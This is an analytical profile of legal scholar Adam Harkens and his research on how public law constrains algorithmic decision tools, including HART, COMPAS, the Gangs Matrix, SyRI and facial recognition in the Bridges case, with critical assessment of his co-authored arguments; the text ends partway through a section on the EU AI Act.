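# Adam Harkens: a legal scholar of algorithmic decision-making by public authorities

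## Education, career and first papers, to 2020

Adam Harkens is a lecturer in public law at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. He studies what happens to the legal limits on state power when police forces, courts and government departments let software make or shape their decisions. Most of his examples come from the United Kingdom. He co-wrote several of his main papers, so it matters which views are his alone.

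Harkens earned his doctorate in law at Queen's University Belfast, funded by the Leverhulme Interdisciplinary Network on Cybersecurity and Society. According to the University of Strathclyde, he also worked as a research assistant for King's College London and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, investigating how public authorities in England and Wales were using algorithmic tools. From 2019 to 2022 he was a research fellow at the University of Birmingham, on a programme about such tools in criminal justice, before moving to Strathclyde. He also worked for a time in e-discovery, which involves searching large stores of emails and files for evidence in commercial lawsuits.

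### Algorithmic tools and public law

An algorithmic decision-making (ADM) tool is software whose score, label or recommendation informs or replaces an official's decision. Some ADM tools apply rules that a person wrote. Others come from machine learning, in which software builds a prediction model from patterns in past data. A police force might feed in records of people it arrested years ago and what they did afterwards, and get a model that sorts newly arrested people by risk. The model might link a postcode to a risk score without anyone at the force having written that rule.

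Public law gives public authorities their powers and limits how they use them. Judicial review is the court procedure for challenging the lawfulness of an authority's decision. The judge asks whether the official had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could reach, not whether the decision was wise. Where a fundamental right such as liberty or privacy is at stake, the judge also asks whether the restriction went further than it had to. These limits rest on the rule of law, the principle that officials must exercise power under clear, public and enforceable rules, never arbitrarily. Enforceability is especially important in Harkens's early work, because a limit on power does little good if nobody can show that an authority has crossed it.

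### Algorithmic governmentality and the practice of law

Michel Foucault used "governmentality" for the art of steering how people behave, which a ruler can often do without giving orders. In 2012 the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy argued that data mining had brought a new form of it, which she named algorithmic governmentality. Companies and agencies collect vast amounts of data, and software finds correlations and sorts people into profiles that somebody acts on. Nobody has to ask the people anything. Rouvroy calls the resulting knowledge "data behaviourism" because it predicts conduct without regard to people's motives or their own accounts of themselves.

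In *The ghost in the legal machine*, Harkens (2018) asked why lawyers might take to profiling. He starts with how legal work gets done, drawing on a 1992 study by John Morison and Philip Leith, who described legal knowledge as something lawyers negotiate under a timetable, where the best point is the one that works. A lawyer short of time and money can use profiling to screen out risky cases before a firm takes them on, do the tedious research that firms used to give to juniors, and estimate how a particular judge tends to rule or how long a court will take.

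Profiling can also be used to win arguments in court. Data from phones, cars and household devices can place a person at a location and suggest what they intended, and a story built from such data looks objective. Harkens thinks the story's accuracy hardly matters so long as it persuades. He speculates that a percentage from a risk profile might one day seem a perfect fit for the civil standard of proof, which requires only that something be more probable than not.

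Harkens disagrees with Rouvroy about how algorithmic governmentality relates to neoliberal government. Rouvroy held that the two contrast, because neoliberal government works by producing enterprising people who treat life as a series of investments, while profiling bypasses the person. Harkens replies that neoliberal government needs only people who take part in the market with a modicum of self-knowledge, accurate or not. Harkens also considers algorithms ideal instruments for what the sociologists Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose call government at a distance, where a calculation in one place leads to action in another without a direct order. For example, car insurers fit a box that records driving and charge careful drivers less. Advertisers bid for a web user's attention in the milliseconds a page takes to load, using a profile that can be wrong as long as the campaign is profitable. Broward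 County in Florida bought its risk assessments of criminal defendants from a private company, Northpointe, reportedly for $22,000 a year.

The insurance example supports Harkens best, because a driver who knows about the box has a reason to brake gently. The Broward County example seems to fit his argument less well. Northpointe would not disclose how it turned 137 questions into a score, so a defendant could not adjust to it, and Rouvroy's picture of power that bypasses the person seems closer to the facts there. Harkens also holds that neoliberalism is plastic enough to capture any object. That makes his claim hard to test, since it is unclear what sort of algorithmic government could count against it.

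Harkens also disagrees with Rouvroy about critique. She asked whether knowledge of this kind brings critique to an end. People can argue with a claim about the world, but a statistical output tends to look like the world itself, with no author to argue with. She was not interested in whether the predictions were valid, but Harkens thinks critics should start there. He borrows the sociologist Luc Boltanski's distinction between a staged "reality" and the messier world it is supposed to represent, and argues that every such staging contains contradictions that somebody can expose.

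He finds two assumptions in machine learning especially vulnerable: that the people in the training data resemble those the tool will later score, and that the data describe each person fully enough. In his deliberately silly example, an insurer's model might classify everybody who watches *Better Call Saul* and bought a suit online last year as a lawyer who can therefore afford a higher premium.

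Harkens thinks law is well suited to this kind of criticism because lawyers are creative and the opposing side has a reason to look for flaws. Neglecting it is also dangerous, because judges follow precedent and a method that courts accept early may become standard practice. *The Ghost in the Legal Machine* suggests that an advocate might even let an opponent introduce algorithmic evidence purely to challenge its accuracy at trial. Harkens grants that such criticism is easier to recommend than to carry out. As the Northpointe example shows, an advocate cannot examine a calculation that its owner keeps secret. The article is conceptual and does not draw on interviews or courtroom observation, and Harkens ends by calling for that research. A later paper examines how a litigant could discover such a flaw.

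### Whether software could replace a judge

Harkens co-wrote the next article with Morison, whose account of legal work had shaped the previous one. *Re-engineering justice?* (Morison and Harkens, 2019) sceptically examined the idea that advanced computing might replace judges. Strathclyde's record of the article lists 49 citations.

Harkens and Morison begin with alternative dispute resolution (negotiation, mediation and other ways of settling disputes outside court), where automation has gone furthest. Their examples include a German service for disputes over online trading, experiments in which randomly selected volunteer jurors decide disputes, and Uitelkaar, a Dutch platform that succeeded the pioneering Rechtwijzer system. In England, people can already use a website to apply for a divorce, bring a money claim or appeal against a parking penalty. They developed the same material in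 a companion chapter, *Algorithmic justice* (Harkens and Morison, 2020), published a year later.

Success of this kind is harder to repeat in a courtroom than it may seem. In mediation, the parties' agreement settles the dispute, so a tool only has to help them agree, but a judge's decision binds the losing party without their agreement. Morison and Harkens note that in 2015 even the official advisory group on online dispute resolution did not propose taking the final binding decision away from humans, although it expected artificial intelligence to diagnose legal problems, support negotiations and assist judges.

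Some tools already influence what happens to people in the criminal process. The two main examples are COMPAS, Northpointe's risk assessment in the United States, and HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool of Durham Constabulary in the north of England. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Harkens, 2019), a short article that Harkens wrote alone that autumn, explains how both work. HART uses 34 facts about a person whom the police have just arrested. Most concern criminal history, but they include age, gender, postcode data and the number of police intelligence reports on that person. The model consists of 509 decision trees, each of which uses a sample of the data and votes for low, moderate or high risk.

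Durham considered it worse to give a dangerous person a low score than to give a harmless person a high one, so it designed the tool to put borderline cases in the higher-risk group. The group matters because someone at moderate risk can qualify for an out-of-court disposal, which deals with the offence without a trial, while someone at high risk goes on through the courts.

The argument over COMPAS was about race. Journalists at ProPublica compared scores in Broward County with what defendants did over the following two years. Among those who committed no further crime, COMPAS had put 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants in the higher-risk categories. Northpointe answered that its scores predicted equally well for both groups. Both sides can be right. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. In each group, a tool flags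 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend, a false-alarm rate of 40%. In the second it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who would not reoffend, a rate of 10%. When reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool can have flags that are equally reliable for both groups and also make the same proportion of mistakes in both, so somebody has to choose between the two.

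Harkens describes Northpointe's case as one of statistical fairness and ProPublica's as one of political and legal fairness. This distinction is too simple, because both sides were defending a statistic and each statistic involves a political choice. His broader complaint, which does not depend on the distinction, is that public authorities were deciding what counts as fair treatment through design decisions and policy documents, in what he calls something of a legal vacuum. He argues that legal concepts such as the duty to give reasons or the right to a fair trial should change only through the courts or legislation.

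Morison and Harkens doubt that algorithms will ever fully reproduce judging, because they see the legal process as a social activity to which conflict is essential. People in court contest what happened and which rule governs it. They may also contest whether anyone should be using a given tool at all, and running the tool cannot settle that dispute. The command theory of law, usually associated with the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, instead holds that law consists of a sovereign's orders, which can make judging look like matching facts to orders.

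They say outright that their doubt has nothing to do with computing power or the ability to solve hard mathematical problems, which has helped the article age well. The legal software of 2019 consisted largely of risk scores and search services that answered questions about case law. Today's language models can do far more, but greater capability does not refute an argument about who takes part in a social process and on what terms. The argument is limited in another way, because a government could accept all of it and still automate parking appeals on the view that cheap and quick decisions are good enough for small disputes. Even if the result would not be judging, people might still want it, so a critic of such a scheme would need to explain what the losing motorist has been denied.

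Finally, Morison and Harkens warn against treating semi-automated justice, in which software advises and a human judge decides, as an escape from the known problems of full automation, though many people find this compromise reassuring. Once judges have a risk score, they approach the case as a question about a "high-risk" defendant, and that label reflects the choices that Durham or Northpointe made about errors. Harkens had already written in 2018 of "blind deference" by officials who cannot see how a machine reached its answer.

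### Proving an error inside an automated system

Human judges can keep control of these systems only if someone brings the errors before them. *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State* (2020), which Harkens wrote with Joe Tomlinson and Katy Sheridan, addresses this problem. Tomlinson was a public lawyer at the University of York and research director of the Public Law Project, where Sheridan had been a research fellow. The three fear that parts of automated government could become practically immune from judicial review because nobody could prove a breach, even though every legal limit remained in force.

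In an ordinary case a claimant attacks an official's reasoning, which is usually recorded in a decision letter or a file. The courts work almost entirely from written evidence, starting with the material the decision-maker had, and hear live witnesses only in exceptional cases. Under the 1981 case *Powis*, the other evidence a judge will normally admit concerns a fact that the official's power depended on, whether the procedure was proper, or bias or other misconduct. Judges allow expert witnesses only where the court reasonably needs them. They do not usually order the parties to hand over documents, relying instead on the duty of candour, under which a public authority must explain the relevant facts and its reasoning fully and honestly, even where that hurts its case.

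Tomlinson and colleagues think this textbook account was out of date even before algorithms were involved. In *UNISON* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down fees for employment tribunals, partly because of statistics about their effect, and accepted well-constructed examples of imaginary claimants as evidence. In *RF*, the same year, a judge rejected a welfare policy because the department had no proper empirical research to support it, and the government then reviewed about 1.6 million benefit awards. In a 2018 case about child asylum seekers in France, the Court of Appeal found that the government had seriously breached its duty of candour, and that the missing evidence had in effect misled the lower court judge.

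Automation makes the position worse because the system can be opaque. Following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, the paper separates three causes of opacity, which can occur together. An authority or its supplier may deliberately conceal how the system works, the code may be open but readable by few lawyers, or the model may be so complex that even its builders cannot follow how it reaches a result.

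Their example of the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens applied to stay in the UK after Brexit, shows what a claimant would face. An applicant proves her identity on a phone app and completes an online form. The system sends her name, date of birth and national insurance number to the tax and benefits departments, where software called the Citizen Matching Layer searches their databases. The results go back to the Home Office, whose own algorithm, the "business logic", checks for a continuous period of residence. The applicant then sees a pass, partial pass or fail. Without a full pass, she must send further evidence to a human caseworker. The outcome matters because settled status is permanent, while pre-settled status lasts five years.

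Suppose she has lived in Britain long enough for settled status but gets only a partial pass. The matching software may have missed records under a former surname, or an employer may have reported her wages late. The business logic may also have treated a short gap in work as an absence from the country. A lawyer would plead each cause differently, but she cannot tell which happened. The material before the decision-maker, the most basic category in *Powis*, would be the matched records and the result of the check, but the Home Office does not retain the automated checks. Candour is of little use here, because a department can be honest and still have no record to disclose.

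She would have to build her case from other sources. Tomlinson and colleagues expect claimants to rely more on design documents, such as data protection impact assessments, training manuals and data-sharing agreements between departments. The tax authority and the Home Office signed such an agreement for this scheme in 2019. These documents record what officials meant the system to do, and they warn that illegality often lies in the difference between what was promised and what happens in practice. Data protection law gives her a right to learn what personal data the departments hold about her. If a decision was made solely by automated means, the law may also entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", though scholars dispute how much that phrase covers. The Home Office could argue that the decision was not solely automated, because a caseworker is involved at the end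 of the process.

The authors also point to methods from journalism and communication research. In a scraping audit, a researcher sends a system repeated queries and studies the responses. In a sock-puppet audit, a program poses as many different users. Either could reveal a pattern, but it would be risky for a claimant to send invented migrants through an immigration system, and the authors accept that whether such tests are feasible depends on the legal and ethical setting.

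She might look for other applicants with the same problem and challenge the scheme as a whole, but English courts set a high bar for that. Under the 2015 *Detention Action* ruling, a claimant must show that unfairness is inherent in the system across the full run of cases, not just that some decisions were bad. Because an ADM system runs on a single central logic, the authors ask whether a court would demand proof that the entire system is flawed, which would further protect government from challenge. The single logic could also help claimants, since one proven fault would affect everyone whose records trigger it. She also has at most three months to bring a claim after her grounds first arise, and that time may run out before a data request produces anything useful.

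Even so, the authors consider her better placed than the people on the Gangs Matrix, a Metropolitan Police database that graded suspected gang members and their associates red, amber or green. Those people supplied no information to the database and might learn of it only through its effects, which could include being stopped and searched.

The courts had already required public bodies to disclose some of their calculations. In *Eisai* (2008) the Court of Appeal held that a drug company was entitled to a working copy of the model a health body had used to judge whether its medicine was worth the cost. *Savva* (2010) required a council to explain the formula behind its care budgets, and in *Ames* (2018) the High Court called the Legal Aid Agency's refusal to disclose its fee calculator "untenable". Tomlinson and colleagues read these cases as a sign that judges will adapt old principles, but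 expect those principles to face much harder tests. Their caution is sensible, because in all three cases a public body could explain its calculation and was withholding it. An order to disclose solves that problem, but it helps much less when a model's own builders cannot understand it, and not at all when a check left no record.

Their most useful proposal is that courts might adjust the standard of proof to the kind and degree of opacity, and consider at what point the government must explain how its system works. One route is the duty from the *Tameside* case of 1976, under which a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to gather the information needed to decide properly. An automated system can also log its own workings, so the authority can produce the evidence far more cheaply than the claimant can. This would change the result in the settlement case. If the Home Office had to show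 that the check worked, the missing record would count against the department, which chose not to keep it, instead of against the applicant.

The authors' predictions are less certain. They expect more expert witnesses, more use of dummy systems to demonstrate how software behaves, and lawyers and judges who know the basics of automation. They acknowledge that no one had made an empirical study of evidence in judicial review when they wrote. They criticise other scholars for relying on selective case studies, but their own account of current practice draws mainly on reported judgments, which they admit give only a glimpse of the evidence behind a ruling.

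They also think that the time limit and other rules may need reform. They report a suggestion by Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, that a court could send an algorithm's code to an independent expert or a standing commission for a neutral report. The claimant would then not have to pay for an expert. The report would be incomplete for the applicant with the partial pass, because the code could show how the business logic treats a gap in the records but not which records the matching software found on the day she applied.

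## Birmingham and the study of criminal justice risk tools, 2019 to 2023

At Birmingham, Harkens worked with Karen Yeung, who held posts in the law and computer science schools. They worked on FATAL4JUSTICE?, a project about when a machine may decide about a suspect or an offender, when it should only assist, and when a person should decide alone. A German research funder provided about 1.5 million euros, according to the Volkswagen Foundation's *Five Projects Approved in "Artificial Intelligence" Funding Initiative*. Four German teams covered computer science, neuropsychology, law and political science, while Yeung and Harkens examined whether tools in the UK and the USA respected the basic principles of criminal justice.

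Yeung and Vidina (2019) explained in *Machine Decision-making in the criminal justice system* that the team chose this field because its decisions can deprive people of their liberty and because lawyers have long experience of judging how well humans make them. The team spent its first meeting on vocabulary. Computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by a "good decision", as the psychologist Anja Achtziger told the journalist Judith Blage in *Sentencing with the aid of algorithms*. Harkens was first author of an early joint paper from the project, *The rise of AI-based decision-making tools in the criminal justice system* (Harkens, Yeung and colleagues, 2020), which discussed the risks to judicial integrity.

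The main legal work came later, in a two-part article for the journal *Public Law*. In *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, Yeung and Harkens (2023) argued that developers make constitutional choices without noticing. According to a note on the first page, Yeung drafted the text and devised the framework and the argument, while Harkens carried out the case studies, did the background research and acted as a "critical sounding board".

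In October 2021, Harkens explained why he thought the subject matters to lawyers in an online lecture for a Budapest seminar series. His abstract, in QTA's *Online Research Seminar Series* (2021), presents law as protection for the individual, "whose perspective is often at risk of being lost in larger governance debates". He criticised the European Commission's proposed AI Act because it gave injured people no rights or remedies of their own. This criticism continues his concern with claimants who cannot prove an error in court. His article with Yeung focuses more on preventing the error while developers are building the tool.

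### Contextual detachment

A developer starts by turning a messy task into defined inputs and outputs, leaving out whatever seems irrelevant. Yeung and Harkens call this a "contextual detachment mindset". It does little harm in advertising. If people who buy one shampoo tend to buy a certain toothpaste, a shop can profit from the pattern without understanding it, and a customer who gets the wrong advertisement loses little.

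Police decisions are "rights-critical", meaning that a mistake may violate someone's legal rights. The phrase adapts the engineering term "safety-critical". An engineer's authority rests mainly on expertise, but a police officer's comes from the public through the law. A tool that performs well technically may therefore still lead an officer to act unlawfully.

Yeung and Harkens also worry about patterns that nobody can explain. One medical model linked asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but only because asthmatics reached hospital sooner and got faster treatment. Sending them home because of it would have endangered them. Yeung and Harkens ask authorities to publish a plausible explanation for such patterns and let people rebut it. They do not insist on proof of causation, because that might rule out useful tools.

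A Dutch project called Waterproof shows why the chance to rebut matters. Officials compared the water bills of 63,000 people with welfare records, on the theory that someone who claims to live alone but uses very little water may live elsewhere with a partner. They flagged 457 people and found that 42 had committed fraud. A fifth of those flagged had good reasons for a low reading, such as a broken meter or a system for recycling water. Yeung and Harkens stress that the 42 were only 0.07% of everyone whose bills the officials searched. That percentage is a fair measure of how much the project intruded on privacy for each fraud it found, but a poor measure of accuracy, which depends on the share of flagged people found to have committed fraud, about 9%.

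Whether officials can properly rely on a prediction also depends on what they do with it. In 1926 a judge gave sacking a teacher for having red hair as an example of an absurd decision. But a health authority could properly use red hair to decide whom to warn about strong sun, because the link with skin cancer is understood and anyone can ignore the advice.

### The Gangs Matrix, HART and SyRI

Harkens's case studies cover three tools that scored individuals. One was the Gangs Matrix, which the Metropolitan Police created after the London riots of August 2011. An officer, school or council could nominate someone as a gang member if intelligence from more than one source supported it, such as reports that the person had been seen with someone on the list or had shared posts about a gang. The force combined records of violence, weapons intelligence and local officers' judgement into a "harm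 score", but did not publish the weights. The force also listed possible victims and gave them a score of zero.

Yeung and Harkens say only that the score is "believed" to come from machine learning. The Metropolitan Police describe a score based on violence, weapons and intelligence, which could equally be a points system written by hand. If it is, Yeung and Harkens's objections to secrecy and bad data still apply, but their objections about unexplained correlations are much weaker.

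More is known about HART, largely because Sheena Urwin, then head of criminal justice at Durham Constabulary, wrote a master's thesis about it and put it online. HART was a random forest, a model that combined the votes of hundreds of decision trees. The constabulary and researchers at Cambridge built it from five years of custody records, ending in 2012, to forecast whether an arrested person would offend over the next two years. "High" risk meant a violent offence, "moderate" risk meant a lesser offence and "low" risk meant no offence.

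Durham used the forecast to help decide who could enter Checkpoint, a scheme that postpones prosecution for four months. Only people in the moderate group were eligible. Participants sign a contract that may require therapy, a meeting with the victim or a GPS tag. If they keep to it, they avoid prosecution and a criminal record.

SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting tax and welfare fraud. It linked records of fines, debts, benefits and tax from several public bodies and flagged people for investigation. An investigation could end in a fine or, in serious cases, a referral to prosecutors.

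### Training data and the meaning of an arrest

A developer needs past cases with known outcomes to build a prediction model. Yeung and Harkens contrast this need with the rule that an official must consider what the law makes relevant and nothing else. A magistrate deciding whether to refuse bail, for example, may have to judge whether detention is necessary to stop the accused from offending before trial.

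There is no complete record of who commits crimes, so developers often train risk tools on arrests instead. But police arrest some innocent people and never catch many guilty ones. The authors argue that because these tools predict arrests, their output may be legally irrelevant to a decision about offending. HART had this problem. The authors say such tools should at least carry the label "arrest predictor".

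The case for relabelling is persuasive. The claim about irrelevance is more debatable, because English judges usually let the official decide how much weight a relevant fact deserves. A forecast of arrest might be relevant to future offending even if it is weak evidence of it. The authors accept in a footnote that a substitute measure may be arguable if it reliably indicates what the law requires the official to assess. Their argument is strongest in their own example, in which someone stays in custody solely because of such a forecast.

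Collecting the data can also be unlawful in itself. In 2018 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found that the Metropolitan Police had gathered too much information for the Gangs Matrix, kept informal lists, shared data without proper controls and failed to separate victims from suspects.

### Who bears the errors

Many models give each person a score, and somebody must set the error threshold, which is the score at which the tool flags a person. A false positive is a harmless person whom the tool flags, and a false negative is a dangerous person whom it misses.

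An invented example shows what happens when a developer lowers a risk tool's cut-off to miss fewer dangerous people. Of 1,000 arrested people, 100 would commit a violent offence if released and 900 would not. The police detain everyone the tool flags.

| Invented outcome for 1,000 people | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous and detained (true positives) | 60 | 90 |
| Dangerous and released (false negatives) | 40 | 10 |
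| Harmless and detained (false positives) | 90 | 360 |
| Harmless and released (true negatives) | 810 | 540 |

The lower cut-off catches 30 more dangerous people but also detains 270 more harmless ones, or nine for each additional dangerous person. Mathematics cannot determine whether that trade-off is acceptable. Katharina Zweig, the project's computer scientist, made the same point to Blage, saying that a society that puts security first will lock up more innocent people and that a developer can program the software for either priority.

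Yeung and Harkens think the constitution already settles which kind of error to prefer. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and accept that some guilty people will go free as a result. Yeung and Harkens argue that tools that inform detention should likewise err towards release, though an official might override them to protect, for example, a victim of domestic violence. Durham had done the opposite by putting borderline cases in the higher-risk group.

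Urwin and HART's designer, Geoffrey Barnes, defended that choice with the legal scholars Marion Oswald and Jamie Grace in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018). They openly called the setting a value judgement. They also proposed "experimental" proportionality, under which a police force could try an unproven tool for a limited time and under controls. Yeung and Harkens question why the four declared no conflict of interest, given Urwin's and Barnes's roles in HART. Still, HART is the only one of the three tools whose thresholds the public could examine.

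The constitutional objection applies less well to HART than to bail. Yeung and Harkens base it on pre-trial detention, and at one point they equate a false positive with convicting an innocent person. HART's forecast governed who could join Checkpoint. Someone wrongly rated high risk lost that chance and faced an ordinary prosecution, in which the presumption of innocence still applied. That loss is serious, but calling it a breach of the presumption requires a broader "presumption of harmlessness", which Yeung and Harkens mention but don't develop.

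They make a better objection in a footnote. Checkpoint excluded both the high-risk and low-risk groups, so confusing one with the other could not change who got in. The errors that mattered were those that put people in or out of the moderate group wrongly. Durham's caution may have kept out some violent people whom HART would otherwise have rated moderate, but it also turned away people who really were moderate, whom the scheme was for. A critic can therefore accept everything Durham said about public safety and still conclude that it set the thresholds for the wrong decision.

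### Testing a model and showing its results

Developers usually test accuracy first, which is the share of all predictions that are true positives or true negatives. In the invented example, accuracy is 87% at the high cut-off and 63% at the low one. But a tool that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate while missing every dangerous person.

The accepted manuscript of Yeung and Harkens misdefines accuracy by counting false negatives where it should count true negatives. Both cut-offs would score 10% by that formula, as would any other tool, because the formula gives only the share of dangerous people in the group. The error does not affect their argument that a single number cannot show whether a tool is fit for a legal purpose. They cite work by Zweig and Tobias Krafft that found 31 measures of quality in frequent use. They also point out that the test data are incomplete, because nobody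 knows what the people kept in custody would have done if released.

In his April 2023 speech *Information Law and Automated Governance*, Lord Sales cited research from Durham that found HART more accurate than experienced officers at predicting reoffending. This finding does not answer the objection about thresholds, since a more accurate tool's errors can still fall on the wrong people. But it does expose a weakness in Yeung and Harkens's article, which compares HART with constitutional principles and hardly at all with the custody officers who would otherwise make the forecast. Those officers have their own unwritten biases and thresholds.

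Once the model works, a designer must decide what the official will see. Yeung and Harkens say three legal duties bear on that choice. Officials must be able to give reasons, which is difficult if the software shows them only a colour on a phone. Yeung and Harkens think this duty counts against deep neural networks, whose workings even experts struggle to explain. The person affected must also be able to contest the result, even when the software only made a recommendation. Data protection law gives a specific right to contest a decision only if it is fully automated.

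The last duty is impartiality. Racial bias in past policing can enter the data, and officials may show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. Yeung and Harkens recommend training officers to question the output. They could not find out whether the officials who used the three tools received any explanation with the scores. Sales is more hopeful about explaining decisions, because a well-designed system can keep an audit trail that helps an official do so.

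### The fallacy of equivalence and the *Bridges* case

Yeung and Harkens call it a "fallacy of equivalence" to argue that a new tool needs no new legal authority because it serves the same purpose as an old one. On this reasoning, because police may photograph people in the street, they may also have a computer scan every passing face. Their example is *Bridges*, a legal challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force used cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, lost in the High Court in 2019 and won on appeal in 2020.

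According to the paper, the High Court saw no difference between a live scan and an officer's photograph. That is too simple, judging by the Court of Appeal's summary of the ruling in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). The High Court likened facial measurements to fingerprints and DNA, and held that capturing them interferes with privacy even if the computer keeps them only for a moment. But it held that the police's common law powers to gather information already covered the scanning. It also considered the interference lawful under data protection legislation, a national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies.

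The Court of Appeal rejected the police's comparison of facial recognition with photographs because the technology was new, captured large numbers of people of no interest to the police, and used a computer to process data that the law classed as sensitive. The judges held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The barrister Hugh Tomlinson adds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the force had also failed to assess the data protection risks properly and had breached its equality duty. The court rejected the claim that the scanning was disproportionate, as SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020) reported.

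The appeal therefore supports Yeung and Harkens's analogy but not their remedy, which is for Parliament to expressly authorise any tool that adds to the dangers of the old method. Both sides accepted by then that the police had the power to scan, so the judges did not have to decide that question. The judges also said that a force's published policies can count as law for this purpose. South Wales Police could thus meet much of the criticism by tightening their own rules, without the public debate that Yeung and Harkens want.

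*Bridges* poses a difficulty for their argument about thresholds too. Facial recognition software also has a cut-off, which determines how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and the police can usually change it. The High Court thought it neither necessary nor practical for legislation to fix such settings. The cut-off was not one of the two critical defects that the Court of Appeal identified in the rules.

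In 2020 the Hague District Court accepted that the Dutch state may use data tools against welfare fraud, but held that its tool SyRI intruded too far on private life. Yeung and Harkens praise the judges for recognising that scale matters, because linking many separate records is more intrusive than an ordinary inquiry with the same purpose.

Sales sees less need for new legislation when a human makes the final decision with the software's help. He would prefer Parliament to address automation expressly, but doubts that it has the time. He also argues that accurate automation can promote the rule of law. An official with thousands of benefit claims cannot check each decision against all the earlier ones, but software can apply the same rule every time, without whim.

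Consistency is valuable only if the rule is right, and Sales himself cites Australia's "robo-debt" system, which averaged people's income and wrongly demanded money from many of them. He also warns about secrecy, bias and the loss of human respect, and concludes that the risks and benefits must be weighed for each use. Yeung and Harkens would consider efficiency only after a tool has met the legal requirements. They call constitutional principles "red lines" and say authorities should not use a tool that cannot be shown to comply.

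### A public register

Nobody can check compliance without knowing which tools exist, so Yeung and Harkens propose a public register. For each tool it would give:

1. the legal authority for it and the decisions it informs;
2. the error thresholds and other trade-offs;
3. who made those choices, and how;
4. the data used to build, test and run it;
5. its outputs and what they mean;
6. the type of machine learning and the reason for choosing it;
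7. how the developers tested it, and by which measures;
8. the evidence that its predictors have a causal, or at least plausible, link to the outcome;
9. its intended users and setting;
10. the safeguards against error and abuse.

The nearest official equivalent to the proposed register is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to Sales, government guidance from January 2023 told public bodies what to collect about tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, including training and test data and information about the system. It also suggested assessing the tools' effects on privacy and equality. This overlaps with several items in the register. Sales's summary does not mention error thresholds, who chose them or evidence of causation, the items that would have exposed the mismatch between HART and Checkpoint.

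An authority also needs its supplier's cooperation to complete a form. Sales expects that contractors may refuse to share details even in confidence, and that many public bodies could not understand them anyway. He would therefore let authorities ask an expert commission, which he had earlier suggested for court cases, to certify a system before they adopt it. This would complement the register, where outsiders could read an authority's claims about its tool, because the commission would check whether those claims were true.

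### What happened to the three tools

All three tools are now out of use, but not because a court ruled on an error threshold. The 2020 privacy judgment ended SyRI, and Durham had stopped using HART by the time the article appeared.

The Gangs Matrix shrank by 31% to 2,676 people after a review commissioned by the city's mayor, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor's intervention of Met Gangs Matrix*. In 2022 the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK took the Metropolitan Police to court with the help of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. Shortly before the hearing that November, the force promised a complete redesign, having already removed more than 1,100 people, as Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* reported. The force conceded that the Matrix was unlawful, according to Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to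 be repeated, groups warn* (2024).

The Metropolitan Police stopped using the list on 13 February 2024 and said they would destroy the data a year later. They had long maintained that it saved lives, citing 7,000 people whose convictions and cautions rose before they were added and dropped sharply afterwards. This is weak evidence, because police tend to list people when their offending is at its worst, so some decline was likely anyway, and the force did not compare them with similar people it had left off.

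The Violence Harm Assessment, which replaced the Matrix, scores people on their offences. Katrina Ffrench of UNJUST UK and Louise Whitfield acknowledge that it is more systematic than the Matrix, that it limits how long people stay on the list, and that the force does not share their details with partner agencies. But they report that 67% of the people on the list in May 2024 were Black, and that the force could not explain why.

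## The 2021 response to the EU's AI Act proposal, and what became of it

The European Commission proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021 and took comments until August. One reply came from the LEADS Lab (Legal, Ethical & Accountable Digital Society), a research group at the University of Birmingham that Yeung headed and Harkens helped to found. Yeung's team also worked outside criminal justice, and the university's *Algorithmic accountability* page lists projects on personalised content at the BBC and on the governance of computer vision. Harkens, Yeung and three colleagues wrote another consultation response that year, on British data protection after Brexit, which appears in the university's *Highlight publications*.

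*How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers et al., 2021) set out the lab's response on 5 August. Nathalie Smuha, the first of its seven authors, was a legal researcher at KU Leuven visiting Birmingham. The paper does not attribute its parts to individual authors. Some passages on policing resemble Yeung and Harkens's 2023 article, but the resemblance doesn't show which of the two wrote them, so this report attributes the views below to the group.

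### Legally Trustworthy AI

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Such AI had to be lawful, ethical and robust, but the guidelines explained only the last two. Yeung had belonged to the group since June 2018, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Karen Yeung* profile, so she was now helping to address the requirement that her own group had left unexplained.

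Smuha and colleagues argue that "lawful" cannot just mean complying with existing law, because that law may protect people badly. They propose a more demanding standard, Legally Trustworthy AI, with three pillars: fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. To respect fundamental rights, regulation must prevent the gravest harms and make the right people responsible for the rest. The rule of law requires clear and consistent duties, authorities able to enforce them, and remedies for victims. Democracy requires that the public help decide what is acceptable, and that people learn enough about the systems affecting them to object. Both the regulation and every AI system it permits must meet this standard.

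The authors welcomed much of the proposal. It was binding law with public enforcement, banned some practices outright, and graded risks more finely than the Commission's 2020 white paper. They praised a planned public database of high-risk AI systems, which the Act permits subject to special requirements because of what they are used for. They also welcomed a duty to build logging into these systems, which matters to anyone who later has to prove an error in court.

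### Rights as risks for the provider to manage

Their first criticism concerns how the proposal protected fundamental rights. European human rights law requires the state to show that any restriction of a right is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and a court or similar independent body decides whether it has done so.

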